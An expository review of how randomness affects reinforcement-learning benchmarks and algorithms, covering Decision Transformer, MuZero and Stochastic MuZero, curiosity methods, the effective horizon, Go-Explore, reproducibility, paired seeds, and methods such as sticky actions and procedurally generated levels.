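The Connect Four figure of 0.8 for Decision Transformer is doubtful, because the text of the same paper puts its best average return at 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60% of games. ESPER comes first either way, but Decision Transformer beats CQL if 0.8 is right and clearly loses to it if 0.2 is. In the game 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of the 5 million recorded frames did not improve Decision Transformer.

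Decision Transformer had been competitive with methods that estimate values on the usual benchmarks, but it fell behind CQL on the gambling task and in 2048, so randomness can change the ranking as well as the scores. The proof that the method fails in some stochastic tasks is solid, and the arithmetic of the gamble is easy to check. How much performance it loses in practice is less certain, because the experiments cover only three small tasks, with three seeds each, and ESPER's developers designed those tasks to bring out the problem. The experiments also didn't compare the same game with and without randomness.

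Later methods address the problem by using averages again. Gao and colleagues condition on the *advantage* of an action, which is its estimated average value minus the average value of the situation. If the recorded player in the opening example bet half the time, the situation is worth (−0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.1, so betting has an advantage of −0.9 and the safe point has an advantage of +0.9. An agent conditioned on a high advantage therefore takes the safe point. On benchmarks that included stochastic tasks, their method clearly beat other transformer-based methods and matched the best conventional offline ones. However, it has to learn value estimates, which Decision Transformer had avoided. In one version of their advantage estimate, a setting, λ, controls how much the estimate relies on what actually happened in the recorded episode. With λ = 1, the estimate amounts to the episode's return minus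 a constant, so it is again affected by luck.

Gao and colleagues also describe two other approaches. One, like ESPER, removes information about chance events from the summary of an episode. The other trains one transformer for the agent's choices and another for the environment's responses.

Conditioning on plain returns is still common. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) shows that the network needs only the current return-to-go and does worse when it also receives all the earlier ones. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* feeds the return into the network in a different way. Both improve how the network receives its target, but the target is still the return of a single episode, so the condition that Paster and colleagues proved still applies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws on a 2022 proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues to list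 what such methods need to find an optimal policy. The dynamics must be nearly deterministic, the data must cover expert behaviour, and each return must identify a unique optimal action.

### Planning with one predicted future

Some agents learn a *world model*, which predicts what the environment will do next, and use it to plan. The best known is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*. Guei (2023) describes its three learned functions in *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*. The first turns the observations so far into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and an action and returns the next internal state and a reward. The third estimates the value of an internal state and suggests promising actions. Before each move, MuZero uses these functions in a tree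 search that tries out sequences of actions inside the model.

The second function is deterministic and gives one next state per action, so the search tree can't represent random events such as dice rolls. When an action could lead to several outcomes, the model has to blend them into one prediction, which can mislead the search.

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a walk in a forest. The agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or go to the forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. It then hugs the bear or runs away. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. The best plan in the forest is to hug only the teddy, which has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the agent should stay at home.

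Now suppose a model predicts the reward from the actions alone, without representing which bear appears. If the agent has hugged 95% of teddies and 5% of grizzlies, 95% of its hugs went to teddies. The model learns that "forest, then hug" earns 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.925, so a planner using it goes to the forest. The hug gets credit for the luck of meeting a teddy, much as the gamble did in Decision Transformer's recordings.

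Training the model on recordings of an agent that hugs at random would remove this bias, but the planner would still undervalue the forest. The model would correctly predict 0.25 for hugging and 0 for running, so the forest would appear to be worth at most 0.25, when it is really worth 0.5. The search compares fixed sequences of actions and cannot represent the plan "hug if it is a teddy". If staying at home gave a reward of 0.4, the planner would wrongly stay. Rezende and colleagues name MuZero as a prominent example of this type of model. MuZero searches again after every real observation, so it could still run once it saw the grizzly, but this would not correct the earlier decision about whether to enter the forest.

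*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero to fix this. The algorithm splits each transition into two steps. The agent's action first leads to an *afterstate*, the situation after the action but before any chance event. In backgammon, this is the board after a player has moved and before the opponent rolls the dice. A chance outcome then leads from the afterstate to the next state. The search tree therefore alternates between decision nodes, where the algorithm selects an action, and chance nodes, where it draws an outcome from learned probabilities. In the forest example, the walk leads to a chance node with two branches. The algorithm can choose between hugging and running separately in each branch, so the search computes the correct value of 0.5.

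The algorithm learns the possible chance outcomes without being told what they are. During training, an extra network compresses what happened next into one of a fixed number of codes, and the model learns how likely each code is after each afterstate. Schrittwieser (2022), in a blog post of the same title, reports that the model found 21 possible outcomes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. In Go, which has no chance events, it found only one.

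Stochastic MuZero played as well as MuZero in Go, which has no chance events, and far better in the full game of 2048, where a new tile appears on a random empty square after every move. Guei puts its average 2048 score at about 510,000 points, compared with 625,377 for Guei's own program, which searches with the true rules instead of learned ones. In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero beat GNUbg Grandmaster, a strong conventional program, while searching far fewer positions. This shows that an agent can plan well with chance events it has learned, but because the opponent wasn't MuZero, the result doesn't measure how much MuZero loses by leaving chance events out.

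A model that predicts only one future can struggle even in chess if it has to predict the opponent's moves. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* treats those moves as chance outcomes and plans over them, and its method significantly outperformed a version of MuZero trained on recorded games. More recently, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle*, trained a planner with chance nodes on a puzzle with randomly drawn blocks, and it averaged 6,544 points out of a possible 6,750.

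Two planners can therefore tie on a deterministic task and differ widely on a stochastic one. The evidence is somewhat more direct than for Decision Transformer, because the same two algorithms played both Go and 2048. But these are very different games, and the comparison comes from the developers of the new algorithm. A cleaner test would add randomness to one game and change nothing else. MuZero's developers did this for Ms. Pac-Man, training five agents with sticky actions at a probability of 0.25 to check that MuZero was not exploiting determinism. But Ms. Pac-Man is only one of the 57 games they used, and a repeated action usually matters less than a dice roll, so even an unchanged score would be weak evidence of how well MuZero would play backgammon.

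### When one predicted future is enough

MuZero's model does not have to predict what will really happen. It only has to lead to the right value. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that a deterministic model $f$ can achieve this for one step, even in a stochastic environment:

$$V(f(z)) = \mathbb{E}[V(z')]$$

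Here $z$ is the current internal state, $z'$ is the random next state, and $V$ is the value function. Suppose a gust of wind is equally likely to push a robot left, to a place with value 0, or right, to a place with value 1. If value changes smoothly between the two places, some point between them has value 0.5. The model can predict that point and get the average value right, even though the robot never lands there.

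The proof requires that the possible states form a connected set and that values and transition probabilities vary continuously. It shows that a suitable model exists, but not that training will find it. It also covers only a single step, and a plan that starts from the midpoint is of little use if the robot must steer right after a push to the left and left after a push to the right. This probably explains much of the difference between tasks, since MuZero can still work when chance events change the value slightly but not the best next action.

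Replacing the deterministic model with a random one and leaving the training rule alone causes a new problem. MuZero's training compares the value of a predicted state, $V(\hat{x})$, with a value $v$ computed from what really followed, and penalises the squared difference. When the prediction is itself random, the average penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat{x}) - v)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[V(\hat{x})] - v\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(V(\hat{x})\big)$$

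The first term measures the error that training should reduce. The second penalises the model for predicting a range of outcomes, even when that range is correct, so the model learns too narrow a range. An earlier analysis, *λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023), found that the resulting bias in the value estimates depends on how much value varies across the possible next states. This bias can be negligible in a mildly random environment but serious in a highly random one.

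The 2025 paper corrects the penalty by drawing several predictions, estimating the variance term and subtracting it. On 1,000 small artificial problems, the correction made no difference when the environment was nearly deterministic but reduced the error in the value estimates as randomness increased. The corrected method would therefore have shown no advantage on a benchmark without randomness.

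The same researchers also trained agents to control simulated humanoids and dogs. On the dog tasks, stochastic models beat deterministic ones even though the simulator is deterministic, probably because their errors are harder for the agent to exploit. On the humanoid tasks, a deterministic model did best. A stochastic model's better score on a deterministic benchmark may therefore have nothing to do with how well it handles randomness in the environment.

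### Rewarding surprise

In some games, reward is so rare that an agent acting at random almost never finds any. The usual example is Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must collect keys and avoid traps across many rooms. Researchers often add a reward for curiosity in such games. The agent learns to predict what it will observe next and receives a bonus equal to its prediction error. As situations become familiar, the agent learns to predict them and the bonus disappears, so it moves on to new ones.

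Rewarding prediction error works if every error is a sign of something left to learn. In a deterministic environment, the error can in principle fall to zero everywhere, but random events keep it above zero permanently. If the next observation is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent trains. An agent that maximises the bonus may stay with such an event forever, because the bonus rewards noise as if it were novelty. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television showing random static that an agent never stops watching.

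Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, studied the problem in BYOL-Explore, a curiosity method that predicts a compressed description of the next screen and had reached superhuman scores on hard Atari games. Their modified version, BYOL-Hindsight, measures how well the agent can explain an outcome after seeing it. For example, someone who bets on a six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed one to five. Given that fact, anyone who understands the game would expect the loss.

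BYOL-Hindsight does this with an additional network that takes the outcome and produces a summary of its unpredictable part. The agent reconstructs the outcome from the previous situation, its action and this summary, and its bonus depends on the remaining error. If the summary contained the whole outcome, the error would always be zero, so a second training term penalises the summary for carrying information about the situation or the action. In theory, the bonus falls to zero once the agent has learned everything that can be learned, even where the environment is random.

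On Montezuma's Revenge without sticky actions, BYOL-Explore and BYOL-Hindsight explored equally well. With sticky actions, BYOL-Explore stopped making progress almost immediately when curiosity was its only reward, and did only slightly better when it also received the game's points. BYOL-Hindsight still explored most of the rooms in both cases. Because the game was the same, this is the most direct of the comparisons between deterministic and stochastic tests. The difference was large, but each result comes from three seeds, which are too few to measure its size. The evidence that the gap extends to other games is weaker. BYOL-Hindsight scored higher on most of the ten hardest Atari exploration games with sticky actions, but with only one seed per game.

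The type of noise matters too. In a small maze, Jarrett and colleagues also tested Random Network Distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for failing to predict the output of a fixed random function of the current screen. The function always gives the same output for the same screen, so RND should resist noise. Without added noise, RND, BYOL-Explore and BYOL-Hindsight all reached the maze's four checkpoints. When obstacles moved at random, BYOL-Explore got stuck after about two checkpoints, while the other two methods still reached all four. When random pixels sometimes covered the view, RND also did worse, because the agent never saw the same screen often enough to learn the function. When the pixels appeared only if the agent chose to do nothing, BYOL-Explore chose that action endlessly.

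Agents can fall into such traps even in a deterministic emulator. In the Atari game Bank Heist, new banks appear in places the agent cannot predict, presumably because their locations depend on details its network fails to work out. BYOL-Explore stalled in this game even without sticky actions, while BYOL-Hindsight scored far higher.

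## When does a deterministic benchmark give the right answer?

Sticky actions lowered DQN's score by at most 11% on the five Atari games where they ruined the Brute's score. An algorithm like DQN makes little use of determinism, so a deterministic test may predict its performance under noise quite well. Determinism can also be useful to researchers because it makes a simulator easier to search and a program easier to debug.

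### Looking a few steps ahead

The random policy's *Q-function* gives the average return for taking each possible action and then acting at random. In the dry corridor, a robot moving at random needs two moves on average to leave each square. Starting in A, it needs five moves on average to reach the goal if it first goes right, and seven if it first pushes up against the wall. Ignoring the ten-move limit, the average returns are 5 and 3. A *greedy* agent, which always takes the action with the highest value, therefore goes right. It also chooses correctly in B and C, so it plays perfectly even though the values come from random play. On the slippery floor, the two values drop to 3.5 and 1.5, but going right is still the best action.

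Random play can also mislead. A narrow cliff path to a large prize looks bad if the agent would soon stumble off it. The remedy is to look further ahead, choosing the first $k$ actions carefully and assuming random play only after those. Laidlaw and colleagues turned this idea into a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP):

1. From the current position, GORP tries every list of $k$ actions, $m$ times each, and finishes each episode with random moves.
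2. It averages the returns for each list and keeps the first action of the best list.
3. It fixes that action, moves on to the next time step and repeats the process until the end of the episode.

With $A$ possible actions and episodes of $T$ steps, this takes $T^2 A^k m$ steps of play. If $m_k$ is the smallest number of repeats that gives GORP an even chance of finding an optimal policy, the *effective horizon* is

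$$H = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

and the cost becomes $T^2 A^H$. In the worst case, the cost grows with $A^T$, so a task is much easier than the worst case when $H$ is far below $T$. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, $H$ is at most 10.2, which means about 180 million steps of play for GORP instead of more than $10^{25}$. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

To see how common such tasks are, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic tasks. It contains 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a suite of generated video games) and 33 MiniGrid mazes. They limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps so that a program could list every state and compute the best possible return exactly. They then trained PPO for five million steps on each task.

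| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy play on the random policy's values is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Greedy play on those values is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded on 77% of the tasks in the first row and 29% of those in the second. The effective horizon also predicted PPO's training time about as well as DQN's training time did (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.77). Much of a task's difficulty therefore seems to depend on how soon random play reveals the good actions, and random play can reveal them early with or without noise. But GORP, which produces a fixed list of actions, found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN on more than half of the tasks. BRIDGE is therefore a reasonable measure of how hard it is to find good actions, but a poor measure of whether an agent can react to events.

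### The same tasks with sticky actions

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added sticky actions to all 155 tasks, with a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. GORP solved only 26 of these versions, because it relies on returning to exactly the same position. Its successor, SQIRL, also learns from random play, but it trains a neural network to predict the return from the current state and action, so it can use what it learned in similar positions. Its policy is also closed-loop.

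SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that both failed. On more than half of the 155 tasks, greedy play on the random policy's values still earned at least 95% of the best possible return. The explanation for why some tasks are easy therefore held despite the noise. The researchers helped SQIRL by searching for suitable values of $k$ and $m$ on each task separately. They present it as a tool for understanding other algorithms, not as a practical alternative to them.

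The two standard algorithms swapped rank with sticky actions. DQN solved more of the deterministic tasks than PPO (117 versus 95), but fewer with sticky actions (76 versus 96). The two studies set up their runs separately, which may explain part of the change. A stricter criterion probably doesn't explain it. With sticky actions, an algorithm passed if its average over 100 test episodes reached the optimum at any of about 500 checks, so a slightly imperfect agent could pass by luck.

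DQN can also lose far more than 11% of its score. In the Breakout experiments by Nagarajan and colleagues, it averaged 29 points with sticky actions, while the groups trained without them averaged between 109 and 147. The agents trained with sticky actions also explored less and were tested differently, so the noise may not explain the whole gap.

Sticky actions are also a mild form of noise, because they usually delay a move by one step and the agent can try again. They are especially mild for methods that learn from random play, since repeating a random action gives another random action. A rare disaster would be harder to handle. If a move ruins the agent once in a thousand attempts, several hundred random episodes will probably not reveal the danger, and $m$ would have to be much larger. The BRIDGE results don't show whether SQIRL, PPO or DQN would work in such an environment.

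### Solving the game first and adding noise later

Sometimes the aim is to find a solution, and a deterministic simulator helps with the search. In November 2018, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, announced scores far above any previous algorithm's. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, describe the method in detail. Its first phase searches a deterministic copy of the game:

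1. Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached, each with the actions that led there. It shrinks every screen to an 11-by-8 grey image and treats situations with the same image as one.
2. It picks a situation from the archive, favouring promising ones, and returns to it by restoring a saved state of the emulator.
3. It explores from there with up to 100 random actions. It adds new situations to the archive and replaces a stored route when it finds one with a higher score, or a shorter one with the same score.

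Like the Brute, this phase produces only fixed lists of actions. The second phase uses them to train a neural network that can handle noise. PPO first trains the network from a point near the end of a recorded route, in a noisy version of the game, until it scores at least as well as the recording. The starting point then moves gradually back to the beginning of the game. With one recording, only 40% of attempts succeeded, but with ten recordings, all five attempts did.

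In the original announcement, the only noise was a random number of idle moves at the start. After criticism, Lehman and colleagues tested the same agents with sticky actions, then trained new ones with sticky actions in the second phase. The table gives average scores on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best previous algorithm averaged 11,347.

| How the archive told situations apart | Idle moves only | Same agents, tested with sticky actions | New agents, trained and tested with sticky actions |
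|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken screens | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| Player's position, room, level and keys | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |

The first agents lost 45% and 85% of their scores when the noise changed, so a little randomness at the start of the game had not prepared them for randomness throughout. Part of the larger drop may be due to the longer time limit that Lehman and colleagues used in some of the original tests. Training with sticky actions recovered most of the loss in the first row and about half of it in the second.

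These new scores did not address a further objection from critics, that most competing algorithms were trained with noise throughout, while Go-Explore was trained with it only after finding a route. In a noisy game without saved states, an agent has to learn how to return to a distant room before it can search beyond it, whereas Go-Explore could return by restoring a saved state.

Lehman and colleagues conceded that their results did not cover training under noise, where Random Network Distillation still held the record. But they argued that engineers often train in a simulator, which they can usually make deterministic, and need only the final policy to handle noise. They proposed separate benchmarks, one with noise only in testing and one with noise in both training and testing. Ecoffet and colleagues gave the same caveat about training noise for their 2019 scores of 43,763 without domain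 knowledge and 666,474 with it.

The condition is reasonable when a good simulator exists and the goal is a working policy, but it is not met when an agent has to learn directly on a physical machine. The type of randomness also matters. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of poker, where no sequence of actions reliably leads to a hand with two aces. A search in a simulator that always dealt the same cards could find such a hand, but further training could not make the same actions work reliably with a shuffled deck.

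*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) used sticky actions for all final tests. With them, the two-phase method averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, or 1,731,645 with domain knowledge. Across eleven hard games, the second phase usually scored at least as well as the routes found in the first, but on Gravitar the score fell by 43%.

They also built a version that needs neither determinism nor saved states. It trains a policy to return to a chosen situation by following the archived route, then explores from there. With domain knowledge, this version averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge, well above the earlier record of 11,618, so returning before exploring is useful even under noise. But that average is only 6% of what the two-phase version scored with domain knowledge. The gap doesn't show exactly how much determinism contributed, because the two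 versions also differ in other ways and the policy-based one was still improving when training stopped.

### Finding out why a result changed

When a training run goes wrong, an engineer wants to repeat it exactly while taking more measurements or changing one thing. Nagarajan and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time in their Breakout experiments, and the final scores within each group of five runs differed as follows.

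| Source left free to vary | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Choice of stored experiences | 7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 12% |
| Random trial actions | 17% |
| Sticky actions | 38% |
| Initial weights | 44% |

Ordinary runs could not separate these effects, because all the sources vary at once. However, five runs per source are only enough to rank the sources roughly. Nagarajan and colleagues found that variance differed significantly between initial weights and GPU arithmetic at the lenient 10% level, but not between initial weights and trial actions.

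Robot simulators can add unintended randomness. The widely used Gazebo simulator often exchanges messages with the learning program through separate software, so an action may take effect a varying number of physics steps late. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) removed these messages and made the simulator wait for each action. The same actions then produced effectively identical flight paths in 100 trials. Five PPO runs with the same seed produced identical networks at every checkpoint and a final return of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds had an average final return of 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27.

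Exact repetition slows computation on GPUs because a fixed order of additions rules out some of the fastest ways to divide the work. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that one such rewrite reduced matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%. It also reports that the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, is deterministic from end to end. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), an early set of routines for repeatable language-model output cut throughput by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running such models, reduced the overhead to about 34% and helped extend the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

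Few comparisons need bit-identical results, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not include them in its definition of reproducibility. Its definition requires that others can trace what the experimenter did, that the experimenter measures the variance, and that the conclusion does not depend on one seed.

### Giving both algorithms the same luck

A repeatable random number generator can also make a stochastic test more precise. If two controllers fly through different gusts, one may win because it had better weather. Testing both on the same recorded gusts removes that difference from the comparison. Statisticians call this method *common random numbers*.

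For $n$ pairs of runs, each with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ between the two scores in a pair, the variance of the average difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1 - \rho)}{n}$$

With $\sigma = 100$ and ten pairs, the standard error is 44.7 if the scores are uncorrelated and 14.1 if their correlation is 0.9. Getting a standard error of 14.1 without pairing would take ten times as many runs. A negative correlation makes pairing less precise than using independent runs.

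Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, paired seeds in a simulated economy where a government learns its tax policy. The government was trained with and without the option of a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. When its goal combined growth with equality, the option lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The paired 95% confidence interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which leaves the direction of the effect uncertain.

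The correlations for wealth inequality and economic output were between 0.68 and 0.99, but this was a favourable case. The two versions used the same learning algorithm and differed in one policy option, and Sharma suspects that each seed led both to a similar tax regime. Runs of two different algorithms may have little in common after the first few steps. Nagarajan and colleagues note that in a game with sticky actions, agents with the same exploration seed soon reach different states, where the same random action no longer has the same effect. Pairing is therefore more likely to help when testing trained agents on the same mazes or gusts than when training them from scratch. The environment also needs its own random number generator. Otherwise, one extra random draw by an agent would change all later gusts.

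### Questions a deterministic test can answer

A deterministic test can show whether an algorithm can find a good solution in a given simulator, and whether a change to the program altered its behaviour. It can rank algorithms for uses that are themselves deterministic, such as solving a fixed puzzle. It also gives a fair first indication of which tasks are hard to explore, at least when the noise added later is mild. But the ranking of PPO and DQN on BRIDGE reversed when a quarter of the actions became sticky, so a ranking meant for a noisy setting needs a noisy test.

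## How can randomness be added to a benchmark, and what does each way test?

A designer can add randomness to the starting position, the actions sent to the simulator, the observations it returns, the layout of the levels, or the rules for how the simulated world changes. Each prevents the agent from relying on a different shortcut. For example, an agent that copes well with delayed actions may still have memorised every maze it trained on.

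| Method | What it changes | Shortcut it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random no-ops | The agent waits a random time before playing | A single memorised list of actions | One list per starting state |
| Human starting positions | Play begins at a point taken from a person's game | A single memorised list | One list per starting state |
| Uniform action noise | A random action sometimes replaces the chosen one | Long memorised lists | Memorised levels |
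| Random frame skips | Each action lasts a random number of frames | Precisely timed lists | Memorised levels |
| Sticky actions | The previous action sometimes repeats | Precisely timed lists | Memorised levels |
| Procedurally generated levels | Layout and objects differ between episodes | Memorised levels | Deterministic rules within each level |
| Observation noise | What the agent sees | Reliance on exact readings | Memorised lists |
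| Random events | What happens regardless of the action | Plans that assume a single future | Events of other kinds |
| Drifting dynamics | The rules, over time | Habits that suit one set of rules | Memorising the schedule of the drift |
| Hidden state | How much the agent sees | Reacting to the current screen alone | Memorised lists |

Observation noise and hidden state have no effect on an agent that plays a memorised list, because it ignores its observations anyway.

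### Changing the start

Atari game programmers relied on the player as a source of randomness. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that many games drew random numbers from a generator that advanced once per frame, even on the title screen. People take varying amounts of time to start playing, so each game unfolded differently. A program that always starts on the same frame loses this variation, but random no-ops ("no operation" actions) restore some of it.

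Hausknecht and Stone also suggested that ideal randomness should lower the scores of an agent known to memorise, but not those of an agent that evolved with occasional random actions. Adding up to 499 no-ops lowered both agents' scores. It changed the memorising agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it was already zero. However, Machado and colleagues name Freeway as a game where no-ops have no effect, perhaps because they had shorter waits in mind.

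Starting positions taken from human play put the agent in more varied situations, but someone has to choose them, and the scores are hard to compare. For example, a player can win 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not in one that starts halfway through.

Neither method adds any chance after the start, so a memorising algorithm like the Brute still does well.

### Changing the actions

Uniform action noise has a small probability of replacing the agent's chosen action with a random legal one. In Hausknecht and Stone's experiment, a probability of 0.005 per frame was enough to drastically reduce a memorising agent's scores. Over 2,000 frames, the chance that no action is replaced is less than 1 in 10,000. The drawback is that a single random action can be fatal however well the agent plays. In Q\*bert, for example, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by hopping over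 the edge once.

Random frame skips change only how long each action lasts. In older versions of the Atari software, each action lasted two, three or four frames, with equal probability. The action the agent chose always starts immediately, but the agent can't respond to anything that happens until the action ends.

Sticky actions, which Machado and colleagues proposed as the standard, delay the new action instead. If the agent chooses $a_t$, the game executes

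$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

where $A_{t-1}$ is the action it executed in the previous frame and $\varsigma$ is usually 0.25. If the agent keeps asking for the new action, the probability of a delay of exactly $k$ frames is $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$. (The paper prints the formula with the two probabilities swapped.) The action therefore starts on time in 75% of cases, one frame late in 19% and two frames late in 5%. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds at 60 frames per second. According to the Farama Foundation, 0.25 was the highest value at which human testers noticed no lag.

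Machado and colleagues had three design aims. The executed action should depend only on the agent's choice and the previously executed action, which keeps the game close to a Markov decision process. Algorithms that do not exploit determinism should perform as well as they did before randomness was added. The method should also require no changes inside the emulator.

They use Q\*bert to explain why sticky actions are gentler than a random delay of fixed length. Suppose the player is hopping towards the edge of the pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can switch to "do nothing" before landing on the last cube, and the old action will probably stop in time. With a random delay, the old action continues until the delay ends, so it is more likely to carry the player off the edge.

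For a memorised list of 100 actions, each different from the last, the probability that the game executes every one on time is

$$0.75^{100} \approx 3 \times 10^{-13}$$

or about 3 in 10 trillion. No manageable set of lists covers all the possibilities, whereas 30 lists are enough for 30 fixed starts. This number shows how rarely an episode repeats exactly, but not how much a late action matters. With random frame skips, the chance that 100 actions all have their planned length is smaller still, about $2 \times 10^{-48}$, yet a blind policy that tolerates small timing errors could succeed under either method.

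The 0.25 setting is still in use, for example on seven Atari games in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026). But EnvPool, a library that runs many environments in parallel, sets the probability to zero by default.

### Changing the levels

A neural network can memorise the right response to each screen of each training level, rather than a list of actions, and sticky actions don't disrupt this kind of memorisation. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using small mazes where the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones, for at most 2.1 points per maze. Their best agents trained on ten mazes scored 2.1 on those mazes and −0.1 on new ones. With 10,000 training mazes, the best agents scored 2.1 on both the training mazes and new ones.

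In a harsher version, the researchers gave each object in the training mazes a positive or negative reward at random, so nothing the agents learned would help in a new maze. After training on 1,000 such mazes, the best agents still scored 2.0 on them by memorising which objects had positive rewards in each one, but scored −0.1 on new mazes.

Zhang and colleagues then tested agents on their training mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions or both. Agents that failed on new mazes still scored highly in these tests, probably because a late move left them close to their usual path. Only testing on separate mazes showed that they had memorised the training mazes. Adding the same randomness during training did not stop agents from memorising, although random starting positions improved scores on new mazes a little.

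*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games in which software generates an unlimited supply of levels, varying the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. In the standard test of generalisation, an agent trains on 500 levels of a game and then plays levels drawn from everything the generator can produce. The gap between its average return on the training levels and on new levels measures how much of its skill is specific to the levels it trained on.

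PPO agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, training scores also rose once the set of levels was large enough. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mix of easier and harder levels, which works like a curriculum. The gap should be read alongside the scores themselves, since an agent that plays all levels equally badly has no gap.

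They also imitated the structure of an Atari game by training agents on a fixed sequence of levels. An agent had to complete each level to reach the next, and rarely got past the twentieth. Judging by its training score, the agent seemed to be making progress, but when the levels came in random order, it showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Procgen is deterministic within each level. Even the enemies in the game Chaser, which seem to move at random, follow choices fixed by the level's seed. Procgen therefore tests whether an agent can handle a new situation, as SMACv2 does with its random teams, but not whether it can recover when an action goes wrong. Its test levels are also the same kind as its training levels, since both come from the same generator.

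### Changing observations and dynamics

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that can add disturbances to over 60 tasks, most of which involve simulated robots. One module alters the observed state or reward, another alters the action, and a third alters the environment, for instance the wind or the length of a robot's torso. The disturbance can be random, or an adversary can choose it to do the most damage. It can occur at every step or only occasionally, and during training or only in testing.

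In one experiment, PPO agents on HalfCheetah had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 added to their observations or actions. Their performance fell quickly as the noise increased, and fell further if they had trained without it. SAC also got worse. In another experiment, gravity oscillated between its normal strength and twice that, and the wind varied too. The score of OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing dynamics, dropped significantly. False readings chosen adversarially by a language model reduced PPO's score on the Ant task more than random noise from the same range did.

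Noise sometimes helped PCRPO, an algorithm that weighs reward against safety limits. On Walker2d, it did better with disturbed actions or safety signals than without. Gu and colleagues conclude that some noise in training may improve performance. But elsewhere in the same paper, PCRPO's reward fell when they disturbed the robot's observations, so the benefit depends on the disturbance.

In a complex simulator, it can be hard to tell why noise hurts an algorithm. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) provides tiny artificial environments, some with only eight states and eight actions, in which the experimenter adjusts one difficulty at a time. With transition noise of 0.1, for example, one step in ten leads to a randomly chosen wrong state. Other settings add noise to rewards, delay them, or show each state as an image that the software randomly shifts, rotates, flips or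 rescales. A complete DQN run took about 35 seconds on one laptop core, so 50 runs fit into half an hour.

Learning became harder as the images varied in more ways, and DQN's performance fell more than that of Rainbow (an improved version of DQN) or A3C (an older relative of PPO). Random shifts hurt learning the most, which surprised the researchers because image-processing networks are supposed to handle shifts well. Shifts also had the most possible values, and DQN improved when the researchers allowed fewer. They could check this quickly only because everything else stayed fixed. Rajan and colleagues warn that the small environments reveal broad trends and are not suitable for choosing an algorithm's settings for a complex task.

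### Five types of uncertainty in four Atari games

The *STORI* benchmark brings several of these methods together. It sorts uncertainty into five types:

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Action-dependent | $P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{\tilde a} C(\tilde a \mid a)\, P(s' \mid s, \tilde a)$ | A random action replaces the chosen one 30% of the time |
| 2.1. Random events | $P(s' \mid s,a) = \int P(s' \mid s,a,\xi)\, dF(\xi)$ | A brick in Breakout survives 25% of hits |
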